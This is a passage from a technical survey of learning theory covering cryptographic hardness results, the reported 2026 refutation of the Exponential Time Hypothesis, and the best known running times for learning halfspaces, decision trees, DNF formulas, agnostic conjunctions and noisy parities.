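Valiant already had such an argument in 1984, based on pseudorandom functions, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had just introduced. A pseudorandom family contains 2^n functions on n bits, each with a circuit of polynomial size. By definition, no polynomial-time algorithm that can query an unknown function can distinguish a random member of the family from a function whose labels are all independent coin tosses. But we could distinguish them with an efficient learner by running it on the unknown function with ε = 0.1 and testing its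 hypothesis on fresh random inputs. The hypothesis would be right about 90% of the time on a member of the family and about half the time on coin tosses, so no efficient learner for the family can exist. About 720 examples are enough for n = 100 by the counting bound, so the difficulty is computational.

This argument works even with uniform inputs and membership queries, but only for classes rich enough to contain pseudorandom functions. The adversary can extend the hardness to simpler classes by choosing a distribution whose inputs already include the results of part of the computation.

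Kearns and Valiant used public-key cryptography to show that some functions are hard to learn. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each ciphertext, paired with its message, is a labelled example of the decryption function. If she could learn that function from these examples, she could read other people's messages. So no efficient algorithm can learn the decryption function of a secure cryptosystem.

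In a miniature version of the RSA cryptosystem, the public number N is 55, the product of the secret primes 5 and 11. To encrypt 7, we cube it and take the remainder on division by 55, which is 13. To decrypt 13, we raise it to the power 27 and take the remainder again, which gives 7. The decryption exponent, 27, is easy to compute from the two primes, but when N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to find the exponent from N alone. For a yes-or-no label, the learner can try to predict only the last bit of the message. Earlier work had shown that doing this even slightly better than guessing is as hard as recovering the whole message.

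Computing such a power directly seems to require a deep circuit, because it involves squaring again and again. Kearns and Valiant put the squares into the input. Instead of 13 alone, the example contains 13 and its successive squares modulo 55:

13, 4, 16, 36, 31.

Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, decryption now only requires multiplying the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers, and 13 × 4 × 36 × 31 leaves remainder 7. The secret exponent determines which numbers to multiply, and a circuit of logarithmic depth can do the multiplication. The extra numbers do not help the eavesdropper, who could have computed them herself, so the function is just as hard to learn even though it is now much simpler.

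This works only because the adversary chooses the distribution. Every input with positive probability contains a number and its successive squares, a structure that a uniformly random string almost never has.

In *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov (2006) applied the method to cryptosystems based on lattices, grids of points formed by whole-number combinations of given vectors. Decryption in these systems reduces to an AND of conditions on weighted sums of bits and of products of two bits. If the input includes all those products as extra bits, each condition becomes a halfspace. Klivans and Sherstov write that they use non-uniform distributions "to help us with the computation". Their approach does not extend directly to DNF formulas, because the decryption functions contain parities.

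Hardness for DNF formulas came from another source. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, used random K-SAT formulas, which are ANDs of randomly chosen clauses with K literals each. When the clauses far outnumber the variables, almost every such formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of 0s and 1s makes all the clauses true. An algorithm refutes random formulas if it recognises almost all of them as random but never, except with a small probability of error, mistakes a satisfiable formula for one. A learner for DNF formulas would make this possible:

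1. Group the clauses into bundles of q clauses that share no variables, where q grows slightly faster than log n.
2. Toss a coin for each bundle. On heads, keep it and label it 0. On tails, replace it with a fresh random bundle and label that 1.
3. Run the learner on the labelled bundles and check whether its hypothesis does clearly better than guessing.

Suppose the original formula is satisfiable, and fix a satisfying assignment. It satisfies every clause in the bundles we kept, but it satisfies all the clauses in a fresh bundle only with probability (1 − 2^(−K))^q, which is about 2.5 × 10^(−12) for K = 3 and q = 200. So, almost certainly, a bundle has label 1 exactly when the assignment violates at least one of its clauses. The assignment violates a clause when it makes all K literals false, which is an AND of K conditions. With a suitable encoding of bundles as bit strings, the labelling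 rule is therefore a DNF formula with q terms, and the learner must find a good hypothesis.

If the original formula is random, the kept and fresh bundles have the same distribution, so the labels are coin tosses. A hypothesis that takes far fewer bits to write down than there are labels will almost certainly do little better than guessing. The sample must therefore be larger than anything a given polynomial-time learner could memorise, which is why the assumption has to cover formulas with n^d clauses for every d.

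The exact assumptions, and the classes for which they rule out polynomial-time learning with any form of output, are as follows:

| Assumption | Classes ruled out |
|---|---|
| One-way functions exist: some function is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of random inputs | Circuits of polynomial size |
| No randomised polynomial-time algorithm can do one of the following for random N: invert RSA; factor N when it is the product of two primes that each leave remainder 3 on division by 4; recognise squares modulo N noticeably better than by guessing | Boolean formulas of polynomial size; finite automata; constant-depth circuits of threshold gates |
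| No polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest nonzero vector in every n-dimensional lattice where that vector is shorter, by a factor of about n^1.5, than any vector not parallel to it | Intersections of n^c halfspaces, for any constant c > 0 |
| For every d there is a K such that no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random K-SAT formulas with n^d clauses | DNF formulas with q terms and intersections of q halfspaces, for any q that grows faster than log n; conjunctions and halfspaces in the agnostic setting |

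Any one of the three statements in the second row is enough. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1.

These results leave few classes of DNF formulas that might be efficiently learnable. Formulas with a constant number of terms are learnable by the CNF method, and Servedio reports that Daniely and Vardi later ruled out efficient learning whenever the number of terms grows with n, under a slightly different assumption. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz could not determine whether decision trees or intersections of a constant number of halfspaces are hard to learn. No known algorithm efficiently learns even intersections of two halfspaces. Cryptography provides evidence that decision trees are hard to learn. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson proposed cryptosystems whose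 decryption functions depend on only O(log n) bits and so have decision trees of polynomial size. If these cryptosystems are secure, no polynomial-time algorithm learns decision trees under every distribution.

### What the refuted hypothesis takes away

Each of these assumptions denies only that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) went much further. It held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it independently in October 2026, with algorithms that their AI models had found. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the time for OpenAI's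 algorithm, which handles clauses of any fixed length, as a polynomial factor times

2^O(n log log n/√log n).

This is still far from polynomial. The ratio log log n/√log n tends to zero, but with base-2 logarithms it is about 0.66 even when n is 2^100.

The learning results that are no longer supported are those that estimated how much more than polynomial time a learner needs. In *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022) assumed ETH for randomised algorithms and showed that no proper learner for decision trees with s leaves runs in time n^O(log log s), up to smaller factors in the exponent. The bound held even for learners that could answer with a DNF formula, and even when the target depended on only log s bits. Bshouty (2023), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes*, extended it to monotone targets, whose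 label never changes from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. This extension held even if the learner knew the distribution and could compute the target on every input with positive probability. Both proofs start from problems that would be hard under ETH and reduce them to learning problems. The reductions are still valid, but there is no longer a reason to believe that the original problems take as long as ETH implied.

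The bounds might still be true, because refuting a hypothesis does not refute everything that follows from it, and the new algorithm does not give a faster way to learn decision trees. Both papers also use a separate conjecture about Set Cover, the problem of finding the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element, to derive a stronger bound of n^Ω(log s), which would match the best known algorithm. The new algorithms do not directly refute this conjecture, but Koch and colleagues had cited ETH-based lower bounds as the evidence for it, so it is now less secure too.

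Ruling out a polynomial-time proper learner for decision trees does not require ETH. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved hardness even for learners that can make membership queries, settling a question open since 1993. Servedio lists similar results for DNF formulas, with and without queries, that assume only that NP and RP differ. The 2023 paper contrasts its result with an algorithm that uses queries to properly learn decision trees in almost polynomial time under the uniform distribution.

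A 2^o(n) algorithm does not contradict any assumption that excludes only polynomial-time algorithms. It comes closest to contradicting the assumption about random K-SAT, since an algorithm that decides every K-SAT formula also refutes the random ones, but it is too slow to violate the assumption as Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz state it. A stronger version that excluded all 2^o(n) algorithms would now be false. Their evidence for the assumption was that the best refutation algorithms they knew needed about n^(K/2) clauses to run in polynomial time, and that a large family of standard methods provably takes exponential time on formulas with slightly fewer clauses.

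The new algorithm matters less for the cryptographic assumptions. Factoring has had algorithms much faster than 2^(cn) for decades, and they haven't refuted the assumption that it takes more than polynomial time. A faster K-SAT algorithm also doesn't automatically speed up other problems in NP. Fortnow gives the examples of Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman, where it doesn't improve on known algorithms because translating these problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

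OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a result showing that the closest vector problem, the problem of finding the lattice point nearest to a given point, is hard even to approximate within a polynomial factor. This is consistent with the assumption that Klivans and Sherstov used but does not prove it, because their assumption concerns the shortest vector in lattices where that vector is unusually short.

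No one has shown unconditionally that any of these classes is hard for general algorithms, and P versus NP is still open. If P = NP, all of the hardness results above would fail. As Pitt and Valiant point out, for almost any reasonable class, a learner could then draw enough examples and find a concept that fits them, all in polynomial time. An unconditional proof of hardness would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. But no known method rules out efficient learners with unrestricted output by assuming only that P ≠ NP.

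Before their work on K-SAT, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, with Nati Linial, had derived the hardness of learning DNF formulas from a much stronger assumption about random constraint problems. Servedio recounts that Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer soon found an efficient algorithm that refuted this assumption. Their algorithm did not learn DNF formulas, however, and Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz recovered the hardness result from the weaker K-SAT assumption, for formulas with slightly more terms.

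## How much slower are the best distribution-free algorithms for the same class?

The hardness results rule out polynomial time for several classes under their assumptions, but superpolynomial algorithms may still be much faster than exhaustive search. How much slower the best distribution-free algorithm is than the best one for uniform inputs depends on the class. With random examples, it is no slower for halfspaces or decision trees. For DNF formulas, the time rises from quasi-polynomial to exponential in roughly the cube root of n. For intersections of two halfspaces, nobody had a distribution-free algorithm faster than 2^(cn) until 2026.

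### Close on average, or right at every input

The low-degree algorithm only needs a polynomial that is close to the target on average, so the polynomial may be badly wrong on the few inputs that an arbitrary distribution D makes likely. A distribution-free learner can instead look for a polynomial that is positive at every input where the target is 1 and negative at every input where it is 0. The target's threshold degree is the lowest degree of any such polynomial.

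If every target in a class has threshold degree at most d, linear programming can learn the class. The unknowns are the coefficients of a polynomial p, one for each set of at most d bits. Writing the labels as y = ±1, each example (x, y) gives the constraint

y p(x) ≥ 1.

This is linear in the coefficients, since x is known. The target's own polynomial satisfies all the constraints after rescaling, so the program has a solution. With N coefficients, the hypotheses have VC dimension at most N, and the general bound for consistent learners gives a sample size of order (N ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. For fixed d, N is of order n^d, so the procedure takes time n^O(d) times a polynomial in 1/ε, whatever the distribution D.

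Halfspaces have threshold degree 1 by definition, so linear programming learns them in polynomial time under every distribution, an observation that Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026) credit to Blumer and colleagues in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*. The low-degree algorithm has a weaker guarantee for the same class, even though it assumes uniform inputs. It needs a degree of order 1/ε² to approximate the majority vote of many bits on average, and so takes time n^O(1/ε²).

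A decision tree with s leaves has threshold degree at most log₂ s. To show this, we rewrite the tree as an ordered list of rules, where the first rule whose condition holds gives the output. At the root, one of the two subtrees has at most half the leaves. We list the rules for that subtree first and add the root's test to each of their conditions. The rules for the larger subtree come next and don't need this test, because any input that gets that far in the list must belong there. We repeat this within each subtree. A condition gains a test only when the number of leaves falls by at least half, so no condition involves more than log₂ s bits.

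For example, the tree "if x₁ = 1, output x₂; otherwise output x₃" becomes four rules. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, output 1. Otherwise, if x₁ is 1, output 0. Otherwise, if x₃ is 1, output 1. In all other cases, output 0. With bits 0 and 1, the corresponding polynomial is

p(x) = 8x₁x₂ − 4x₁ + 2x₃ − 1.

Each coefficient is larger in absolute value than all the later ones combined, so the first rule that applies determines the sign. Linear programming therefore learns decision trees in time n^O(log s) under every distribution. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler reached this running time in 1989 with a different algorithm. With random examples, the low-degree algorithm takes n^O(log(s/ε)) on uniform inputs, so here too, assuming a uniform distribution doesn't reduce the running time. The assumption does help a learner with membership queries, which can then find the large Fourier coefficients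 in polynomial time.

Low threshold degree is rare. Anthony (2026) proves in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* that almost every function on n bits has threshold degree n/2, rounded up or down if n is odd. A polynomial of that degree has about 2^(n−1) coefficients or more, so linear programming is no better than memorising the label of every input.

### DNF formulas

Known algorithms for learning DNF formulas are much faster under the uniform distribution. Karsten Verbeurgt showed in 1990 that a formula with s terms can be learned from random examples alone in time n^O(log(s/ε)). The learner can ignore terms with more than log₂(2s/ε) literals, because at most an ε/2 fraction of inputs satisfy at least one of them.

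The elimination algorithm can find the short terms if positive and negative examples swap roles. The learner starts with the OR of every possible term up to the length limit and deletes each term that is true on some negative example. The target's long terms don't affect the procedure, because they can only make examples positive and it ignores positive examples. The running time is roughly the number of candidate terms. If the learner can also make membership queries, Jackson's 1997 algorithm runs in polynomial time.

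Under an arbitrary distribution, the long terms may account for most of the positive examples, so the learner has to represent them. The number of true terms minus ½ is a simple polynomial with the right sign on every input. Its degree is the number of literals in the longest term, t, which may be as large as n.

Chebyshev polynomials reduce this degree to about √t. The Chebyshev polynomial T_r has degree r, stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, and satisfies T_r(1 + a) ≥ 1 + r²a for a ≥ 0. For each term of t literals, let u be the number of true literals divided by t − 1. If the term is false, u is at most 1 and T_r(u) lies between −1 and 1. If the term is true, u is slightly more than 1 + 1/t, so T_r(u) is at least 2 when r = √t. Raising T_r(u) to the power log₂(2s) gives at least 2s for a true term and a value between −1 and 1 for a false one. We add these values over all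 s terms and subtract s + ½. The result is negative if no term is true, and positive otherwise because the false terms can lower the sum by at most s − 1. The degree is about √t log₂(2s). For ten terms of 10,000 literals each, rounding the logarithm up gives a degree of 500 instead of 10,000.

Since t may be as large as n, the construction gives a running time of 2^O(√n log n log s). Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025), in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries*, attribute a bound of this form to Tarui and Tsukiji in 1999. In 2001, Klivans and Servedio brought the time down to

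2^O(n^(1/3) log s log n)

by combining Chebyshev polynomials with ordered lists of rules. Call a term long if it has more than t literals. There are 2n literals in all, so some literal appears in at least a fraction t/2n of the long terms, and whenever that literal is false, all of those terms are false. After about (2n/t) ln s such false literals, no long term is left. An ordered list whose conditions involve about that many bits can therefore reduce the formula to one with only short terms, which the Chebyshev construction handles at a further cost of √t log₂(2s) in the degree. Choosing t = n^(2/3) makes both costs of order n^(1/3) log s.

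If n and s are both 1,000, ε is 0.1 and all constants are 1, the running time is about 2^132 for the uniform-distribution algorithm and 2^993 for the distribution-free one. Neither is feasible, and 2^993 hardly improves on memorising all 2^1,000 inputs. The distribution-free algorithm clearly improves on memorisation only for larger n. When n and s are both a million, the times are about 2^463 and 2^39,700, while there are 2^1,000,000 inputs.

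No choice of polynomial can lower the exponent below order n^(1/3). Minsky and Papert showed in the 1960s that an OR of k terms, each an AND of k² separate bits, has threshold degree of order k. This formula has n = k³ bits, so its degree is of order n^(1/3). When k = 10, it has ten terms of 100 bits each, and the always-0 hypothesis is wrong on fewer than one input in 10^29 under the uniform distribution. A constant therefore approximates the function very well on average, even though matching its sign on every input requires a high-degree polynomial.

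Replacing the products of bits with another fixed list of functions doesn't help much either. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues explain that, by a result of Razborov and Sherstov, any list whose weighted sums can represent all k-term formulas must contain at least 2^(ck) functions for some constant c, when k is at most n^(1/3). With membership queries, a learner can choose its functions to suit the target. Their algorithm searches for a stem of each term, meaning a part that lacks at most 2k of the term's literals. A Chebyshev polynomial of degree about √k then represents the remaining literals. The total time is a polynomial in n times 2^Õ(√k), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The previous best time, a polynomial in n and 2^k, dated from 1992.

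Their model also lets the learner propose a hypothesis and receive an input on which it is wrong. A PAC learner can find such inputs by testing the hypothesis on random examples from D, and if it finds none, the hypothesis is probably accurate enough. The algorithm therefore works under every distribution. It runs in polynomial time when k is at most about (log n)², while Jackson's algorithm runs in polynomial time for any polynomial number of terms, but only under the uniform distribution.

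### Functions of several halfspaces

Functions of halfspaces are easy to approximate under the uniform distribution because noise rarely changes their value. The noise sensitivity of a function at rate δ is the probability that its value changes when each bit of a uniformly random input is flipped independently with probability δ. For the majority vote of n bits, the flips typically change the sum by about √(δn), and the sum is that close to zero with probability of order √δ, so the noise sensitivity is also of order √δ. Every halfspace has noise sensitivity of at most this order.

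A function with low noise sensitivity has little Fourier weight at high degree, because flipping a fraction δ of the bits nearly randomises any parity of more than 1/δ bits. The weight above degree 1/δ is at most about 2.3 times the noise sensitivity. If the target is any function of k halfspaces, its label can change only when at least one of the halfspaces changes, so its noise sensitivity is at most of order k√δ. The low-degree algorithm can therefore use a degree of order k²/ε², and it runs in time n^O(k²/ε²). Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio (2002) used this approach in *Learning Intersections and Thresholds of Halfspaces* to obtain the first algorithm that takes polynomial time for constant k and ε.

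They also had a quasi-polynomial algorithm for every distribution, but only for halfspaces whose weights are integers of polynomial size. Threshold degree does not help with general weights because, as Alman, Patel and Servedio explain, Sherstov proved that the intersection of just two halfspaces can have threshold degree proportional to n. Another obstacle is the credit assignment problem. A negative example lies outside at least one of the two halfspaces, but the learner cannot tell which.

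Their algorithm looks for a region in which one of the halfspaces hardly matters. A preliminary transformation places the examples on the unit sphere in n dimensions, so that at least a share of order 1/n lie at a distance of order 1/√n or more from the boundary of the first halfspace. Let w be the direction perpendicular to this boundary, and suppose that enough of these distant examples lie on its positive side. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

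1. Pick a random direction g and consider the region of examples that lie sufficiently far in that direction.
2. If g points even slightly towards w, nearly all examples in the region lie inside the first halfspace. Their labels then depend only on the second halfspace, which linear programming can learn.
3. Outside the region, predict the more common label.
4. Combine many such weak hypotheses by boosting.

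If the distant examples are mostly on the negative side, the learner takes a region in the opposite direction. Nearly all the examples in that region are outside the first halfspace, so the learner can predict a negative label there.

The learner does not know w, so it repeatedly guesses g at random. A random direction in n dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to w, but an alignment of about n^(−1/4) is enough to separate the examples, and a random g reaches it with probability 2^(−Õ(√n)). The region also contains only about a 2^(−Õ(√n)) fraction of the examples. The number of guesses, the number of boosting rounds and the total time are therefore all 2^Õ(√n).

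With more halfspaces, or an arbitrary way of combining them, the learner needs a region where all of them are nearly constant. Handling them in turn can fail, because the region that fixes the second halfspace contains so few examples that most may be exceptions for the first. The solution is to demand a stronger alignment for the first halfspace. If exceptions still dominate, many examples must lie unusually far from the boundary of the second halfspace. The learner can then start again with that halfspace, whose own exceptions will be even rarer. This recursion ends because no example on the sphere can be more than distance 1 from a boundary. For any function of k halfspaces, the time is

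2^(√n (log n)^O(k)),

multiplied by a polynomial in 1/ε. This was the first algorithm for even two halfspaces that takes 2^o(n) time under every distribution.

For a constant number of halfspaces, the distribution-free method is faster than the low-degree algorithm even on uniform inputs once ε is below about n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, because the low-degree algorithm has 1/ε² in its exponent. At ε = 1/n, no 2^o(n) algorithm was previously known, even for two halfspaces and uniform inputs.

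### Agnostic learning with polynomial regression

All the linear programs above need a polynomial whose sign matches every label. In the agnostic setting there may be no such polynomial, and then the programs have no solution. The low-degree algorithm still produces a hypothesis, but its guarantee is weak. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, bound its error by 8 OPT + ε, where OPT is the error of the best concept. If the best halfspace is wrong on 5% of examples, this bound allows an error of over 40%.

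They obtain OPT + ε with L1 polynomial regression, which minimises the average gap instead of the average squared gap:

1. Choose a degree d and draw a sample with labels y = ±1.
2. Use linear programming to find the polynomial p of degree at most d with the smallest average of |p(x) − y| on the sample.
3. Choose the threshold θ between −1 and 1 that gives the fewest mistakes on the sample, and label new inputs by the sign of p(x) − θ.

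This works because the best θ does at least as well as one chosen at random. A random θ mislabels an example with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2, half the gap between p(x) and y. For example, if y = 1 and p(x) = 0.4, the gap is 0.6, and the example is mislabelled only if θ is above 0.4, which has probability 0.3. The error of the best θ is therefore at most half the average gap.

Let c be the best concept and let q be a polynomial of degree at most d that is close to c. The average of |q(x) − y| is at most the average of |q(x) − c(x)| plus the average of |c(x) − y|. The second average is exactly 2 OPT, because labels that disagree differ by 2. Since p fits the labels at least as well as q, halving gives an error of at most OPT plus half the average gap between q and c, apart from sampling error. With squares, labels that disagree contribute 4 instead of 2, and splitting the squared gap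 into two parts adds another factor of 2, which gives the 8.

The algorithm works under any distribution for which the class has low-degree polynomials that are close on average. For uniform inputs, noise provides them. Replace the target with a smoothed version, whose value at x is the target's average over noisy copies of x. The average gap between the two is twice the noise sensitivity. Smoothing multiplies the coefficient of a set S by (1 − 2δ)^|S|, so dropping everything above degree m adds at most (1 − 2δ)^m. For halfspaces we can take δ of order ε² and m of order log(1/ε)/ε², which gives a running time of

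n^O(log(1/ε)/ε²).

The 2006 paper gives a running time of n^O(1/ε⁴) because it bounds the average gap using the average squared gap. It gives n^O(1/ε²) only with the weaker error guarantee of O(OPT + ε).

*Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for Gaussian inputs. It expresses the degree in terms of the Gaussian surface area, which is the size of the boundary between positive and negative inputs, weighted by the Gaussian density. For one halfspace the degree is again of order log(1/ε)/ε², an exponent that seems close to the best possible, and for an intersection of K halfspaces it grows only by a factor of log K. In the original paper, Kalai, Klivans and colleagues also cover log-concave distributions, which include Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex sets. Blais, O'Donnell and Wimmer extended the method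 in *Polynomial regression under arbitrary product distributions*.

A result from September 2026 improves the uniform-distribution bound for polynomial threshold functions, a larger class than halfspaces. A polynomial threshold function of degree d is the sign of a degree-d polynomial, so halfspaces are the case d = 1. Chang, Slote and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimates for the Boolean Surface Area of Polynomial Threshold Functions* that OpenAI proved the average sensitivity of such a function is at most 8d√n. This settles the usual form of a conjecture by Gotsman and Linial. Grebennikov (2026) notes in *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem* that others had already disproved the original, more precise version.

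A bound on average sensitivity implies a bound on noise sensitivity, through a reduction that *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) also uses. The reduction assigns each bit at random to one of 1/δ blocks, then flips all the bits in one random block. Each bit flips with probability δ, independently of the others, which matches the noise in the definition. For a fixed input and assignment, the label is a polynomial threshold function of 1/δ variables, one for each block, so on average at most 8d√(1/δ) of the blocks change the label when flipped. Dividing by the number of blocks gives a noise sensitivity of at most 8d√δ.

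With this bound, the smoothing argument gives polynomials of degree O(d² log(1/ε)/ε²), and L1 regression learns these functions agnostically under the uniform distribution in time

n^O(d² log(1/ε)/ε²).

Daniel Kane's earlier bound had the same dependence on δ up to logarithmic factors, but it had a factor of 2^O(d² log d) instead of 8d. For d = 3, if the constant in that exponent is 1, the earlier factor is 19,683, compared with 24 now, and the degree of the approximating polynomial grows with the square of this factor. The new bound for uniform inputs matches the one for Gaussian inputs, for which Kane had already proved a surface area of at most d/√(2π) in *The Gaussian Surface Area and Noise Sensitivity of Degree-d Polynomial Threshold Functions*. It changes nothing for halfspaces, whose noise sensitivity was already known to be of order √δ, or in the realizable setting, where linear programming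 learns these functions in time n^O(d) under every distribution.

### Conjunctions and disjunctions with arbitrary labels

Without noise, conjunctions are among the easiest classes to learn under any distribution. With arbitrary labels, they stay easy only under well-behaved input distributions, such as the uniform distribution. There, the learner can test the always-0 hypothesis and all conjunctions of up to log₂(1/ε) literals on its sample and keep the one with the fewest errors. For n-bit inputs, this takes time n^O(log(1/ε)). With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, there are about 1.3 billion conjunctions to test. The same method works for disjunctions, the ORs of literals, because negating a disjunction gives a conjunction.

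For L1 regression to succeed under every distribution, its polynomial must be close to the target's value at every input, which is a stronger requirement than matching its sign. The OR of n bits is a halfspace, so its threshold degree is 1, but approximating its value to within a small constant on every input requires degree of order √n. Chebyshev polynomials achieve that degree, and Kalai, Klivans and colleagues used them to learn disjunctions agnostically in time 2^Õ(√n) for constant ε. This running time remained the best known for almost two decades.

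Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and Their Implications*, lowered the time for agnostically learning disjunctions to 2^Õ(n^(1/3)). According to Columbia University's *The Theory Group Wins Big at STOC 2026* (2026), Xi Chen, Shyamal Patel and Rocco Servedio reached the same exponent for conjunctions. They also found a connection with testing whether a function is close to a k-junta, and used it to reduce the number of queries needed for this test from 2^Õ(√k) to 2^Õ(k^(1/3)).

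The following argument shows how an exponent of n^(1/3) is possible. Let f be the best disjunction. The learner keeps a list of candidate literals that may belong to f, at first all 2n. Call an input heavy if more than n^(2/3) of the candidates are true on it. There are two cases:

- **Heavy inputs with f(x) = 0 have probability at least ε.** The learner draws a random example and guesses that it is one of these. If so, no literal that is true on it belongs to f, and the learner can delete more than n^(2/3) candidates at once. At most 2n^(1/3) such deletions are possible, so all the guesses are right with probability at least ε^(2n^(1/3)).
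- **Heavy inputs with f(x) = 0 have probability below ε.** The learner answers 1 on every heavy input, which adds at most ε to the error of f. On the remaining inputs at most n^(2/3) candidates are true, so a polynomial of degree about √(n^(2/3)) = n^(1/3) is close to f, and L1 regression can find one that does as well.

The learner cannot tell which case it is in or whether its guesses were right, but it can repeat the procedure about (1/ε)^(2n^(1/3)) times, try every possible stopping point, and keep the hypothesis that does best on fresh examples. This method is faster than plain regression because it needs a good polynomial only on inputs with few true candidates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the exponent for million-bit inputs falls from 1,000 to 100.

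Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that the old exponent was nearly the best possible for algorithms restricted to correlational queries, which estimate the average of the label times some function of the input. Their learner uses general statistical queries, which can also estimate averages that do not involve the label and so provide information about D.

With this improvement, the time bound for learning noisy conjunctions matches the one for noise-free DNF formulas. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues point out that learning disjunctions agnostically is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas. If a formula has s terms, at least one of them is true on at least 1/s of the positive examples, and it is never true on a negative one. When positive and negative examples are about equally common, this term alone predicts the label better than guessing by about 1/(2s). An agnostic learner for conjunctions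 with ε somewhat smaller than that will find a hypothesis that also beats guessing, and boosting combines such hypotheses into an accurate one. Boosting changes the distribution from round to round, so the agnostic learner must be distribution-free. With ε of order 1/s, the procedure above takes time 2^O(n^(1/3) log s log n), the same as Klivans and Servedio's bound for DNF formulas. A much faster agnostic learner for conjunctions would therefore improve on the best known bound for DNF formulas, which dates from 2001.

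### Best known running times

In the table, "random" means the algorithm uses only random examples, and "queries" means it also makes membership queries. The number of terms or leaves is s. If a bound does not include ε, the running time depends polynomially on 1/ε, except in the distribution-free bound for agnostic conjunctions, which is for constant ε.

| Class | Uniform distribution | Every distribution |
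|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Polynomial (random, 1989), by the distribution-free algorithm | Polynomial (random, 1989) |
| Decision trees | n^O(log s) (random, 1989), by the distribution-free algorithm; polynomial (queries, 1993) | n^O(log s) (random, 1989) |
| DNF formulas | n^O(log(s/ε)) (random, 1990); polynomial (queries, 1997) | 2^O(n^(1/3) log s log n) (random, 2001); polynomial in n times 2^Õ(√s) (queries, 2025) |
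| Functions of k halfspaces | n^O(k²/ε²) (random, 2002); for small ε, the distribution-free algorithm (random, 2026) | 2^(√n (log n)^O(k)) (random, 2026) |
| Conjunctions and disjunctions, agnostic | n^O(log(1/ε)) (random, by simple search) | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) (random, 2025 and 2026) |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree d, agnostic | n^O(d² log(1/ε)/ε²) (random, 2026; older for d = 1) | Not polynomial, even for d = 1, if random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute |

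## Which problems stay hard even under the uniform distribution?

Some problems can stay hard under the uniform distribution because their difficulty comes from the labels. The labels may be noisy, or the class may contain functions whose labels look random. Many distribution-free hardness proofs depend instead on an adversary arranging the inputs, which the uniform distribution rules out.

### Parities with and without noise

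Each labeled example of a parity gives a linear equation modulo 2. Let bits and labels again be 0 or 1, and let s_i be 1 if bit i belongs to the unknown parity and 0 otherwise. The input 110 with label 1 then gives s₁ + s₂ = 1. If 011 also has label 1 and 111 has label 0, the only solution is s = 101, so the target is the parity of x₁ and x₃.

Gaussian elimination solves m such equations in n unknowns in time of order mn² (*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, 2026). Any solution is a parity that fits the sample, so by the counting bound a learner that outputs one succeeds under every distribution. With 100 bits, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives a sample size of about 720. Under the uniform distribution, 110 examples are enough to identify the target with probability above 99.9%. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so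 each wrong parity fits all 110 labels with probability 2^(−110), and there are fewer than 2^100 wrong parities.

A single wrong label can ruin this method. If the label of 111 changes to 1, the solution becomes x₂ alone, which disagrees with the true target on half of all inputs. In the random noise model, each label is wrong independently with probability η, where η is below 1/2. With 100 bits and η = 0.1, the true parity agrees with about 90% of the labels and every other parity with about half, so 300 examples are almost certainly enough to identify the target. The hard part is finding it among 2^100 candidates. A learner could draw batches of 100 examples, solve each batch and test the solution on fresh data, until a batch has no errors. About one batch in 38,000 has none, which is manageable. With 1,000 bits, each batch needs 1,000 examples, and only about one in 6 × 10^45 is free of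 errors.

The best algorithm that Servedio lists for constant η takes time 2^O(n/log n). Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published it in 2003. It uses the fact that the sum of two examples, bit by bit modulo 2, is another example of the same parity:

1. Divide the n bits into about ½ log₂ n blocks, and draw enough examples that many pairs agree on the first block.
2. Add the two examples in each pair. The sums have only 0s in that block.
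3. Repeat with the other blocks until some sums have a single 1, say at bit i. The label of such a sum is s_i, apart from noise.
4. Take a majority vote over many of these labels.

A block has about 2n/log₂ n bits, so the learner needs roughly 2^(2n/log₂ n) examples to find matching pairs, and this number determines the running time. Smaller blocks would require fewer examples but more rounds, and each round doubles the number of noisy labels in each sum. A sum of r labels has a correlation of (1 − 2η)^r with the correct value. For η = 0.1 and r = 16 this is 0.028, so the sum is right about 51.4% of the time. With ½ log₂ n rounds, r is about √n, and a vote of 2^O(√n) such sums is enough.

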